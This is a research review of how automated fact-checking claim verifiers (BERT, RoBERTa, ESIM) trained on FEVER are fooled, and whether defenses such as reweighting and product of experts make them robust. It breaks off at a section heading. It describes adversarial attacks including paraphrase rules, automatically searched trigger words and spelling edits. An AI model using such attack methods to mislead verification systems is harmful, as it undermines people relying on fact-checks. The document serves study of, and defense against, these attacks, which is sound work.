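# Whether adversarial training and debiasing made claim verifiers robust

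## How claim verifiers work, how claims fool them, and how robustness is tested

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge written statements against trusted sources. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: picking out claims worth checking, finding evidence, reaching a verdict and writing a justification. Claim verifiers carry out the third stage. They take a claim and some evidence, and label the claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it, or lacking enough information to decide.

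Most verifiers in this literature were trained on FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims that annotators wrote and then checked against Wikipedia. From 2019 on, researchers showed that verifiers with high FEVER scores made mistakes on reworded or newly written claims, often because they relied on the claim's wording and made little use of the evidence. Several groups then changed how they trained their verifiers and reported gains, but the gains alone don't show whether the verifiers became harder to fool in general or only in the one way their designers had in mind.

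### One claim, its evidence and three labels

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) gives as an example the FEVER claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that names Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer, so the right label is "refuted". If the sentence instead named D'Antoni as the director, the right label would be "supported". If it gave only the film's year and genre, the right label would be "not enough information". A verifier that has learned the task would change its answer in each case.

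Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the *FEVER* dataset of 185,445 claims in two steps. First, annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered those claims in six ways: rephrasing, negating, substituting a similar thing, substituting a dissimilar thing, making the claim more specific, and making it more general. In the second step, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim and marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified a "supported" or "refuted" label. About 55% of the training claims are labelled "supported", 20% "refuted" and 25% "not enough information". The development set, on which most later papers report their scores, has equal numbers of each.

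In the original task a system also had to find its own evidence, and this was the harder part. The best system of Thorne and colleagues chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims, and only 31.87% when it also had to return the right sentences. Handed the annotators' evidence, the same kind of classifier labelled between 80.8% and 88.0% of development claims correctly. (The range comes from the claims with no evidence. The researchers had to give these claims some sentence or other, and an unrelated sentence makes the label easier to guess than a related one.)

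Most work on making verifiers robust tests only the verdict, not the search for evidence. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), for example, assumes an "oracle retriever", a search step that always delivers the right evidence. This keeps search errors out of the results, but a complete fact-checking system can fail during the search. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, rewriting FEVER claims in casual, conversational English reduced the share of relevant documents found by a search component from 90% to 72.2%.

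### Claims that give their own label away

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, tested how well a classifier could do on FEVER without evidence. They trained BERT, a general-purpose language model that Google had released the year before, on the claims alone. It got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing among three equally common labels.

They compare this with 69.7% for NSMN, the leading system of the first FEVER competition, which did use evidence. The eight-point gap understates how much evidence can help. Another evidence-using system in the same comparison scores 52.1%, the figure Thorne and colleagues had reported for a full pipeline that searched for its own evidence, so retrieval errors probably lower the NSMN score too. The gap is much wider when the evidence is supplied. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*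 (2020) reports 61.5% for a claim-only RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT) and 88.9% for the same model with both claim and evidence. Evidence does help these models, but their high accuracy without it is still a problem.

To find the words responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked every two-word phrase *w* by its local mutual information with each label *l*:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) · log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

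The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. The factor in front keeps phrases that occur only once or twice from ranking highest. For "refuted", the highest-ranked phrases were "did not", "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to". In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, compared with a base rate of about 20% for that label. In the development data, the figure is 90%, so a verifier that relies on the cue scores better on the data researchers use to measure progress. An appendix to *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* estimates that giveaway phrases may affect 34.3% of the refuted development claims, 32.8% of the supported ones and 16.2% of the rest.

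A claim-only model can learn most of the advantage from FEVER's phrasing, without prior information about any word. BERT's 61.7% could also have come from information about which claims are false, since its original training text included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues checked this by training an older type of sentence classifier twice, once with word vectors that carry some information about the world and once with random vectors. It scored 57.3% with the informative vectors and 54.1% with the random ones.

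The phrasing comes from how annotators worked. They had to turn true sentences into false ones many times a day, and during trials Thorne and colleagues saw that most had difficulty producing any negation beyond adding "not". They redesigned the annotation screen to highlight claims containing "not" and supplied more examples, and the annotators seem to have switched to phrases such as "failed to" and "incapable of". The dataset contains claims such as "Toy Story is incapable of being a film". Few annotators had a reason to write a *true* claim with a negation in it, because encyclopedias mostly record what happened. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) advises people who build fact-checking systems against testing them on FEVER alone.

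Claim-only scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of labels. Many studies drop the "not enough information" claims, which leaves two labels. On this two-label version of FEVER, a claim-only model scores 79.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Kinds of attack

In this literature, an attack is a claim that a careful human reader would label correctly but a verifier labels incorrectly. The definition includes the human reader because a rewrite that changes the claim's meaning may also change the correct label, and then the verifier has made no mistake.

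Some attacks take a word that usually signals one label and put it in a claim with a different label. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" contains a negation, yet the evidence supports it. Paraphrase attacks reword a claim without changing its meaning, as in "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules that produce both kinds of rewrite from common FEVER sentence patterns. All six systems they tested lost between 11 and 29 percentage points of accuracy on the rewritten claims.

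Multi-part claims join several facts, or require the reader to combine facts from different pages or work out a date. Trigger words are single words, found by automated search, that push many different claims toward the same wrong label. Spelling attacks introduce typos, swapped letters or look-alike characters. Liu and colleagues count 38 published attacks on claims and report that small edits still mislead verifiers built on recent language models. They also list 13 attacks that plant or alter evidence without changing the claim, which is a separate problem with its own defenses.

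### The Symmetric set

If the wording of a claim predicts its label, one remedy is to use a test set in which the wording cannot predict the label. Schuster and colleagues built such a set by hand, in groups of four claim-evidence pairs.

One group starts from a FEVER claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. The original evidence, that he was their point guard for 13 seasons, refutes it. An annotator then writes fictional evidence that supports the claim, that Johnson played for the Giants and no other team. The annotator also writes a new claim, that Johnson played for the Lakers, which the original evidence supports and the fictional evidence refutes. The two claims and two pieces of evidence combine into four pairs.

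| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers (original) | Lakers point guard, 13 seasons (original) | Refuted |
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers (original) | Only ever played for the Giants (new) | Supported |
| Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | Lakers point guard, 13 seasons (original) | Supported |
| Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | Only ever played for the Giants (new) | Refuted |

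Each claim now appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Whatever words a claim contains, the chance that its label is "refuted" is exactly one half. World knowledge alone does not help either, because a model that has learned that Johnson was a Laker, and labels the claims without using the evidence, gets two of the four pairs wrong. The set therefore tests whether a verifier compares the claim with the evidence it is given.

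The researchers started with 239 FEVER pairs, 99 supported and 140 refuted, and ended with 956, none labelled "not enough information". Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time. BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER development claims with the same two labels, but 58.3% on the newly written pairs. NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Its drop is a little larger than it would have been on a random sample, because the researchers started only from FEVER pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly.

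Schuster and colleagues later released a second version of the set, with added cases and a split into 708 pairs for tuning methods and 712 for testing them. Scores on the two versions differ a good deal, which complicates comparisons between papers. For a BERT verifier with no defense, the repository gives 57.46% on the new pairs of the first version, averaged over five training runs, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.13% for its own. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, the untreated BERT score is about 75%. A defended verifier that scored 70% would be well above the first two baselines but below the third. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) and *IBADR* (2023) avoid this confusion by reporting the versions in separate columns. For other papers, it is safer to compare a defense only with the untreated baseline in the same paper.

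### Four other test sets

The Symmetric set tests one weakness. Four other sets cover more ground, at the price of being harder to interpret.

The FEVER 2.0 adversarial set came from a contest described in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019). Teams of "builders" submitted verification systems, "breakers" wrote up to 1,000 claims each to make those systems fail, and "fixers" tried to correct the weaknesses those claims exposed. The organizers released half of each team's claims to the fixers and kept the other half as a blind test. They also checked claims by hand and found that between 65% and 85% of those from the qualifying teams were grammatical and correctly labelled.

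One team wrote 389 of the 498 claims in the organizers' breakdown by attack type, mostly claims that need several facts or some arithmetic with dates. *DeSePtion* (2020), that team's own paper, puts the team's contribution at 501 development and 499 test claims. Difficulty varies widely within the set. Averaged over eight systems, label accuracy was 55.6% on claims with added phrases and 16.1% on claims that require chained comparisons of the sizes of places, so one overall score mixes several skills. Some of the attacks targeted the search for evidence, so Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay remove part of the difficulty when they supply the correct evidence and use only the supported and refuted claims.

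The Triggers set originated in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020). The researchers searched for single words that would push a RoBERTa verifier toward a chosen wrong label when placed before a claim. The search often returned negations such as "nobody" and "neither", which made up 8 of the 18 strongest triggers. Negations can change whether a claim is true, as putting "none" before a true claim tends to make it false. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing the claim's meaning, which left only one negation in the top 18. They then used the text generator GPT-2 to write fluent new claims containing the trigger words. The verifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure averaged over the three labels, fell from 0.866 on ordinary claims to 0.534 on claims with the unrestricted triggers and 0.635 on claims with the meaning-preserving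 ones.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay use a version with 186 claims and warn that results on so few vary a lot. The count does not match the two batches of 156 that Atanasova and colleagues report. The set isolates sensitivity to particular words. This is related to the giveaway-word problem, but an algorithm chose these words by probing a trained model, so nobody had to notice a pattern in the data first.

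Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021), in *Fool Me Twice*, collected claims through a game in which Google employees tried to fool each other. Players wrote true or false claims based on Wikipedia pages, and another player saw two of these claims and had to spot the false one. The guesser could earn up to 120 points but lost some to the writers as time passed and with each piece of evidence requested. A wrong guess earned the writers nothing, which discouraged claims that were impossible to judge. The game produced 12,968 claims, each either supported or refuted, including 1,169 for development and 1,380 for testing.

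Fool Me Twice (FM2) has far fewer claim-only cues than FEVER. A claim-only model scores 61.9% on it, compared with 79.1% on two-label FEVER. A BERT verifier trained on FM2 and given the right evidence scored 78.1%, compared with 93.3% for its counterpart on FEVER. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models got wrong. About a quarter needed reasoning about time, and another quarter needed some other inference, such as working out that a man who married his cousin has a child who is also his second cousin. Paraphrase accounted for 22%. FM2 is closer than the other sets to the way a person might actually mislead, but for the same reason it is harder to tell which weakness a failing verifier has.

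ANLI is the test set least like FEVER. Researchers at the University of North Carolina and Facebook introduced it in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) for natural language inference, the general task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They collected it over three rounds in which people wrote examples that the current model got wrong, training a stronger model for each new round. To test claim verifiers on ANLI, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay treat the first sentence as evidence and the second as the claim. A gain on ANLI would suggest that a verifier has improved at inference in general, rather than only adapted to the habits of FEVER's annotators.

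### Three procedures with one name

Researchers use the phrase "adversarial training" for three quite different procedures.

The most literal form of adversarial training is to collect attacks and train on them. *TMLab* (2019), a paper by one of the breaker teams, uses the term in this sense for the whole FEVER 2.0 contest, in which fixers received the breakers' claims to improve their systems. When the verifier trains on the attack examples in a short extra round, after it has learned its original task, the method is usually called adversarial fine-tuning. Either way, the training can only use attacks that somebody has already thought of.

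A second procedure needs no written attacks. A neural network turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers, and during training an algorithm looks for the small change to those numbers that would hurt the verifier most. The verifier then learns to give the right label in spite of it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y* ) ]

Here *x* is the word vectors of the claim and evidence, *y* is the correct label, θ is the verifier's parameters, δ is the change to *x*, ε is the maximum size of that change, and L is the training loss, which measures how wrong the output is. A small shift in a word's vector resembles swapping the word for a near-synonym, so there is some reason to expect the method to help against light rewording. It is less clear why it should help with a claim that joins three facts.

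The remaining procedure uses a second classifier as the adversary. The verifier's encoder, which turns text into vectors, passes its encoding of the claim to this classifier, which predicts the label without evidence. Training adjusts the encoder to minimize L<sub>verdict</sub> − λ·L<sub>claim-only</sub>, where λ sets the balance between getting the verdict right and making the second classifier fail. This is meant to hide claim-only features, but it risks hiding meaning that the verifier needs. The word "not" in a claim, for example, can give away the label, but it is also part of what the claim means. If the encoder hides it too well, the verifier can't compare the claim with the evidence.

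A report that "adversarial training" worked, or failed, therefore means little until one knows which of these the researchers did.

### What counts as an improvement

Judging a defense requires three measurements. The first is a targeted test of the weakness the defense was built or trained to fix. For a method that reduces reliance on claim-only cues, such as reweighting training examples that contain giveaway words, this test is the Symmetric set. The second is a held-out attack, a kind the defense was neither trained on nor designed for. The third is original-task accuracy, the score on ordinary FEVER development claims, which shows how much accuracy the defense lost on those claims.

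Whether a test set counts as held-out depends on the defense. FEVER 2.0 claims are a held-out attack for a verifier whose designers worked only on giveaway words. But if a verifier was fine-tuned on the released half of those claims, the blind half is a targeted test, even though every claim in it is new.

An invented example shows how the measurements can differ. Suppose a team notices that its verifier labels nearly every claim containing "did not" as refuted. For each refuted training claim that contains a negation, the team adds a supported claim with the same negation, then retrains the verifier. It tests the original and retrained verifiers on 200 new claims with negations, 200 two-part claims without negations, and 1,000 ordinary claims.

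| Test (invented numbers) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: 200 claims with negations | 110 (55%) | 160 (80%) |
| Held-out: 200 two-part claims | 90 (45%) | 92 (46%) |
| Original task: 1,000 ordinary claims | 880 (88%) | 865 (86.5%) |

One of the negation claims is "The Tolven Bridge did not open in 1931", and its evidence says the bridge opened in 1934. The old verifier labels this claim "refuted", while the new one correctly labels it "supported". One of the two-part claims is "The Tolven Bridge opened in 1934 and carries trains", and its evidence says the bridge opened in 1934 but carries only cars. Both verifiers wrongly label this claim "supported", because most of its words match the evidence. The added training examples removed the link between "did not" and "refuted", but the new verifier still counts matching words, a problem the team had not noticed.

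The 25-point gain in the top row is real, and it could be enough for a team that cares only about negations. But it is weak evidence that the verifier now reads more carefully, because the held-out score changed by only two claims in 200, which could easily be chance. The loss of 15 ordinary claims is harder to interpret. Some of the 880 correct answers before the change came from the "did not" shortcut, which still works on ordinary FEVER claims, so a verifier that stops relying on it should lose a few correct answers, though nowhere near 100.

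If the team now adds two-part claims to its training data and the middle score rises to 75%, that row also becomes a targeted test. Someone will then have to write a new kind of attack to find out whether the verifier has improved at anything else.

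## Reweighting training examples that contain giveaway words

Writing new claims to offset a giveaway phrase takes people and time, and Schuster and colleagues decided that building a large training set modeled on the Symmetric set would cost too much. They instead used the counterexamples already in FEVER. Most training claims containing "did not" are labeled "refuted", but some are labeled as supported and others as lacking enough information. Giving these exceptions more weight during training makes the phrase less predictive of the label.

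The method gives every training example a weight based only on the claim's wording and label. It computes these weights once, before training starts, and doesn't change the verifier's design, so it works with any model trained by minimizing a loss.

### Choosing the weights

Each training example *i* starts with a weight of 1 and receives an extra weight α<sub>i</sub>, which cannot be negative. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*, the weighted share is

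share(*w*, *l*) = [ sum of (1 + α<sub>i</sub>) over claims that contain *w* and have label *l* ] / [ sum of (1 + α<sub>i</sub>) over all claims that contain *w* ]

With every extra weight at zero, this is just the fraction of claims containing the phrase that have the label, which is 0.83 for "did not" and "refuted". FEVER has three labels, so the largest of a phrase's three shares lies somewhere between one third, when the labels are evenly split, and 1, when the phrase gives the label away completely. The researchers look for the weights that minimize

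sum over all phrases *w* of [ max over *l* of share(*w*, *l*) ] + λ‖α‖

The first part adds up, over all phrases, each phrase's share of the label it favors most. The second part penalizes the extra weights. ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then minimizes the sum of (1 + α<sub>i</sub>) · L(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>), where L is the ordinary loss on example *i*. A mistake on a claim with an extra weight of 7 adds eight times as much to the total as the same mistake on a claim with no extra weight.

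### A hundred claims with "did not"

Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not", of which 83 are refuted, 10 are supported and 7 lack enough information. These numbers are close to the real proportions. The labels are perfectly balanced when each has the same total weight. Weights can only go up, so that total has to be at least 83.

| | Refuted | Supported | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
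| Number of claims | 83 | 10 | 7 |
| Extra weight per claim | 0 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| Total weight | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The 17 minority claims now carry two thirds of the weight. The verifier will also learn anything else they have in common, such as a topic or an odd turn of phrase. If an annotator mislabelled one of the seven, that error now carries as much weight as almost 12 correctly labelled refuted claims.

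The penalty discourages this, because the last part of the balancing adds the most to it. Extra weights of 3 and 4 on the two minorities would reduce the refuted share from 83% to about 53%, with ‖α‖ at about 14. Lowering it further to 33% raises ‖α‖ to about 37. At some point, which depends on λ, the added penalty outweighs a further reduction in the share.

The example leaves out two other limits. First, each claim has only one weight but contains many phrases, so a weight that makes one phrase more balanced between labels can make another less balanced. In FEVER's training data, 79% of the occurrences of "American actor" are in supported claims. Raising the weight of a supported claim that an American actor did not do something makes "did not" more balanced and "American actor" less so. Second, weights can't create counterexamples. If every claim with a certain phrase has the same label,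 that label's share is 1 whatever the weights are.

### What the weights did to FEVER

Reweighting almost completely balanced the phrases that worried the researchers most. The refuted share of "did not" fell from 0.83 to 0.35, and that of "yet to" from 0.90 to 0.33. The ten leading "refuted" phrases all ended up between 0.30 and 0.35. Schuster and colleagues give the full split for two phrases in slides for a talk on the paper.

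| Phrase | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "did not", original data | 11% | 83% | 6% |
| "did not", reweighted | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| "at least one", original data | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| "at least one", reweighted | 37% | 26% | 37% |

These percentages imply very uneven weights. The average undecided claim with "did not" must have counted about 14 times as much as the average refuted one. For "at least one", the few refuted claims must have counted roughly 30 times as much as the supported ones. So the penalty did not prevent heavy reliance on rare examples.

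Only about 20% of FEVER's training claims are refuted, so a phrase split evenly across the three labels is still weak evidence for "refuted". After reweighting, the local mutual information of "did not" fell to about a tenth of its original value, but it stayed above zero, as it did for the other nine phrases.

### What the verifiers gained and lost

Schuster and colleagues trained two verifiers, BERT and ESIM, with and without the weights. ESIM is an older and smaller network that matches the words of two sentences against each other. They tested both verifiers on the newly written pairs of the Symmetric set and on the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development data. Because the Symmetric set is small and scores vary between training runs, they later trained BERT five times with the weights and five times without, and put the average scores in their code repository. *Mind the Trade-off*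 also reports averages over five runs.

| Verifier | New Symmetric pairs, before | After | FEVER development, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, original paper | 55.9% | 59.3% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| BERT, original paper | 58.3% | 61.6% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| BERT, repository (five runs) | 57.46% | 61.62% | 85.85% | 85.95% |
| BERT, *Mind the Trade-off* (five runs) | 57.9% | 61.7% | 85.8% | 85.5% |

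The gain on the Symmetric pairs is real. In the repository's figures, single runs typically differ from their average by 1.2 to 1.6 points, so much of the original 3.3-point gain could have been luck. An average gain of about 4 points in two separate sets of five runs is much less likely to be chance. On the second version of the Symmetric set, *Mind the Trade-off* found a smaller gain, from 64.4% to 66.5%.

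The gain from reweighting is also small. An untreated BERT verifier scores about 36 points below the human checkers' 94%, and reweighting closed about a ninth of that gap.

The loss on ordinary FEVER claims is less certain than the original paper suggests. BERT lost 1.6 points in that paper, but none in the repository's five runs and only 0.3 points in *Mind the Trade-off*. ESIM lost 4.8 points, more than it gained on the Symmetric pairs, but that figure comes from the original paper alone, and the repository gives no repeated runs for ESIM.

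### Why balanced phrases bought so little

After reweighting, "did not" hardly predicted the label, but the verifier mostly didn't start using the evidence, most likely because a claim can give away its label in ways that counts of short phrases miss.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of a training set with four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a model can still classify all four texts correctly by memorizing the word pairs. It will then classify "not very good" as positive because that text contains "very good".

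Reweighting can balance a phrase across the whole dataset, but a combination of that phrase with other words can still predict the label. Suppose the supported claims containing "did not" are mostly about films and the refuted ones mostly about people. Even if the weights balanced "did not" overall, "did not" together with a person's name would still predict "refuted".

Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing ever longer combinations of words eventually leaves nothing to learn, once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced. Claim verification can avoid this because the label depends on the evidence as well as the claim, so the same claim can appear with different labels. The Symmetric set balances whole claims this way, but that required newly written evidence. Reweighting FEVER can't balance whole claims because each claim has only one label, so there is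 no example of the same claim with a different label to give more weight.

Weak cues are another gap. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should carry information about the label, which is close to what the reweighting objective aims at for phrases. They measure departures from this ideal with the statistic

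*z* = (*p̂* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √( *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *n* )

where *p̂* is the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected if the word were neutral, and *n* is the number of occurrences. With three labels, a word with a 36% share has a *z* of about 0.6 if it occurs 100 times, which means nothing. If it occurs 10,000 times, *z* is about 5.7, far more than chance would produce.

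Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, and found many such words, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to". They then gave a trained model single words on their own. The model's average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the label, for words with a high *z* than for words with a low *z*. On a second dataset, with a different model, the difference was only 2 points. The reweighting objective does little against such cues because it has no term for how often a phrase occurs. A phrase with a 36% share therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, even if it appears in thousands of claims.

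Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) note in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* that cues can also be matters of style or sentence structure, which researchers may not think to look for. Phrase counts miss these cues as well as world knowledge, though Schuster and colleagues' test with word vectors suggests that world knowledge is a minor factor.

Utama and colleagues tried to catch cues of every kind by using a model to weight the training examples. They trained a copy of the verifier for several rounds on a small sample of the data, expecting it to learn mainly superficial patterns. They then multiplied the loss on each remaining example by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the copy gave to the correct label. If the copy gave the correct label a probability of 95%, the example's loss was reduced to a twentieth.

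On the Symmetric set, this raised BERT's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.6%. Utama and colleagues list 66.5% for the phrase-based weights. Targeting a wider range of cues therefore did no better, at least on this test, which is some evidence against missed cues being the whole explanation. However, the wider approach did not require anyone to know the giveaway phrases in advance.

### Whether weights change what a large network learns

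The weakness may come partly from the use of weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) observe that a simple model has to make some mistakes on its training data, and weights influence which ones. But a large neural network can often fit every training example, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 12 makes little difference.

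They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that the networks classified as dogs. The effect also faded when they trained BERT to recognize paraphrases. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments on synthetic data and small images and reached the same conclusion.

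It is uncertain how far this explanation applies to claim verifiers. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, while the FEVER weights differ from claim to claim. Schuster and colleagues also trained BERT for only three passes through the data, so the weights may still have had most of their effect. But the explanation would fit the finding that ESIM, the smaller network, changed more on ordinary FEVER claims than BERT did.

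Other training methods may do somewhat better than reweighting on the same data. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports that training BERT alongside a claim-only model raised its score on the Symmetric set by 9.8 points, but *Mind the Trade-off* later found that this method and reweighting performed about equally well.

### Whether the lost accuracy was worth keeping

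Schuster and colleagues answer the objection that their method makes verifiers worse at FEVER by arguing that the lost points came from the shortcut, which also works on the development data.

This is plausible for ESIM, but the paper doesn't show which claims the verifier got wrong only after reweighting. If the reply is right, these new errors should mostly be on claims whose wording points to the correct label, such as refuted claims with "did not". If they were spread evenly over all claims, that would suggest the uneven weights had just made training worse.

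In the repeated runs, BERT lost almost no accuracy on FEVER after reweighting, probably because it still got many of its answers from the wording of the claim, using cues that the weights had left in place. If it had learned to use the evidence throughout, it should have scored far better than 62% on pairs that require the evidence.

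## Product of experts and other uses of a claim-only model

A claim-only model can catch cues that phrase counts miss, because it is trained to use anything in the claim that predicts the label. From 2019 on, researchers developing defenses used such models to identify training examples that a verifier could get right without the evidence.

Two of these defenses come from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, by Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson. The better known is product of experts (PoE), and several later methods are attempts to fix some of its weaknesses.

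### Multiplying two sets of probabilities

In PoE, each training example goes to two models. The claim-only model gives each label *l* a probability *b*<sub>l</sub>. The verifier, which also has the evidence, gives it a probability *m*<sub>l</sub>. PoE multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*c*<sub>l</sub> = *b*<sub>l</sub> · *m*<sub>l</sub> / ( sum over all labels *k* of *b*<sub>k</sub> · *m*<sub>k</sub> )

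The loss on the example is −log *c*<sub>y</sub>, where *y* is the correct label, and it updates only the verifier. The claim-only model trains at the same time on its own loss, −log *b*<sub>y</sub>, which does not update any layers the two models share. Otherwise, a shared encoder would learn the cues that PoE should keep out of it. After training, the researchers use only the verifier.

Suppose a claim contains "did not", and the verifier is still at an early stage of training.

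| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only model | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Verifier | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.015 | 0.360 | 0.015 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The verifier computes its probabilities from a raw score for each label. Ordinary training pushes up the correct label's score by an amount proportional to 1 minus that label's probability. If "refuted" is correct, the push is 0.60. PoE replaces the label's probability with the rescaled product, so the push falls to about 0.08, and the verifier learns very little from an example whose label is already predictable from the claim's wording.

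If "supported" is correct, the upward push on its score rises from 0.70 to about 0.96. The downward push on "refuted" rises from 0.40 to 0.92, so this example works strongly against the link between "did not" and "refuted". When a claim's wording gives no clue to its label, the claim-only model gives all three labels equal probability, the product equals the verifier's own output, and training proceeds as usual.

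The second defense, debiased focal loss, is closer to reweighting. It multiplies the verifier's ordinary loss by a weight that depends on the claim-only model:

loss = −(1 − *b*<sub>y</sub>)² · log *m*<sub>y</sub>

In the example, the weight is 0.01 if "refuted" is correct and about 0.90, or 90 times as much, if "supported" is correct. A claim with no cues gets a weight of 0.44. The exponent of 2 can be changed, and a larger one strengthens the effect. An exponent of 1 gives the 1 − *p* weight that Utama and colleagues used with their partly trained copy of the verifier.

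### What remains for the verifier to learn

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, set out the probability theory behind PoE. They divide the information in an example into the cue and the signal, which here means the relation between claim and evidence. If the cue and the signal are independent among examples with the same label, then

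P(label | cue and signal) ∝ P(label | cue) · P(label | signal) / P(label)

The claim-only model supplies the first factor, which leaves the verifier to learn the rest.

Suppose two labels are equally common, and a group of claims has wording that favors "refuted" by 9 to 1 and evidence that favors "supported" by 9 to 1. In the training data, half of these claims are supported and half are refuted. An ordinary verifier therefore learns to give each label 50%, while a PoE verifier learns to give "supported" 90% because the claim-only model already accounts for the wording.

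The right answer is 90% on the Symmetric set, where the wording carries no information, but 50% on ordinary FEVER claims, where the wording still helps. The PoE verifier will therefore lose some accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims even if its training went perfectly.

The independence condition is a strong one for claim verification. The word "not", for example, belongs to both the cue and the signal.

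### The original gain and two repetitions

The original paper reported a large gain for PoE with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Two later papers found a smaller gain and a clear drop in ordinary accuracy.

| Method and source | Symmetric set, before | After | FEVER development, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | 56.5% | 66.3% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| Focal loss, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | 56.5% | 64.0% | 86.0% | 83.1% |
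| PoE, *Mind the Trade-off* | 57.9% | 61.7% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| PoE, Xiong and colleagues | 56.5% | 62.0% | 87.1% | 84.0% |

All of these scores are for BERT and the first version of the Symmetric set. On the second version, the two later papers reported gains of only 1.1 and 2.0 points. Both average over five training runs, while the original paper gives no spread between runs for FEVER. The later papers also used a claim-only model that was trained first and then frozen, instead of training both models together. That may explain some of the difference, but a gain of 4 to 6 points is a safer estimate than 10.

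The verifier probably loses accuracy on ordinary claims both because it no longer gets help from the wording and because PoE in effect shrinks the training set, since the verifier learns little from any example the other model gets right. *Mind the Trade-off* examined this on natural language inference, with a weak model whose only input was the number of words the two sentences shared. Most of the lost accuracy was on examples the weak model could solve. Multiplying the weak model's probabilities back in at test time restored accuracy on ordinary examples, but also brought back the poor results on the test designed to defeat the shortcut.

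### Correcting the claim-only model's probabilities

PoE uses the claim-only model's probabilities, not just its predicted label, so it overcorrects when that model is overconfident. Suppose claims with a certain wording are refuted 70% of the time and supported 30% of the time, but the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 90%. To compensate, the verifier learns to give "supported" a probability of 79% when the evidence points neither way, so the wording now biases it toward "supported" instead of "refuted".

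Xiong and colleagues found that the claim-only model's probabilities on FEVER were often wrong. Between training the two models, they fitted a simple formula to convert these probabilities into more accurate ones, which removed about three quarters of the average error. The correction raised PoE's score from 62.0% to 65.9% on the first version of the Symmetric set and from 65.9% to 69.1% on the second. Accuracy on ordinary claims returned to 87.1%, the same as for untreated BERT.

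The recovery on ordinary claims is harder to interpret than the Symmetric gain. FEVER's development data have a different mix of labels from its training data, and Xiong and colleagues note that this affects the ordinary scores. A simpler correction, which changes only the claim-only model's overall confidence, raised the score on the first version of the Symmetric set by 1.3 points and lowered the score on ordinary claims by 2 points.

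Another variant, learned-mixin, trains a small extra component that sets the claim-only model's weight for each example. It did no better than plain PoE, scoring 59.8% in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and 60.4% in *Mind the Trade-off*. The added flexibility also removes the guarantee that the verifier learns only what the claim-only model does not capture.

### Asking for less certainty

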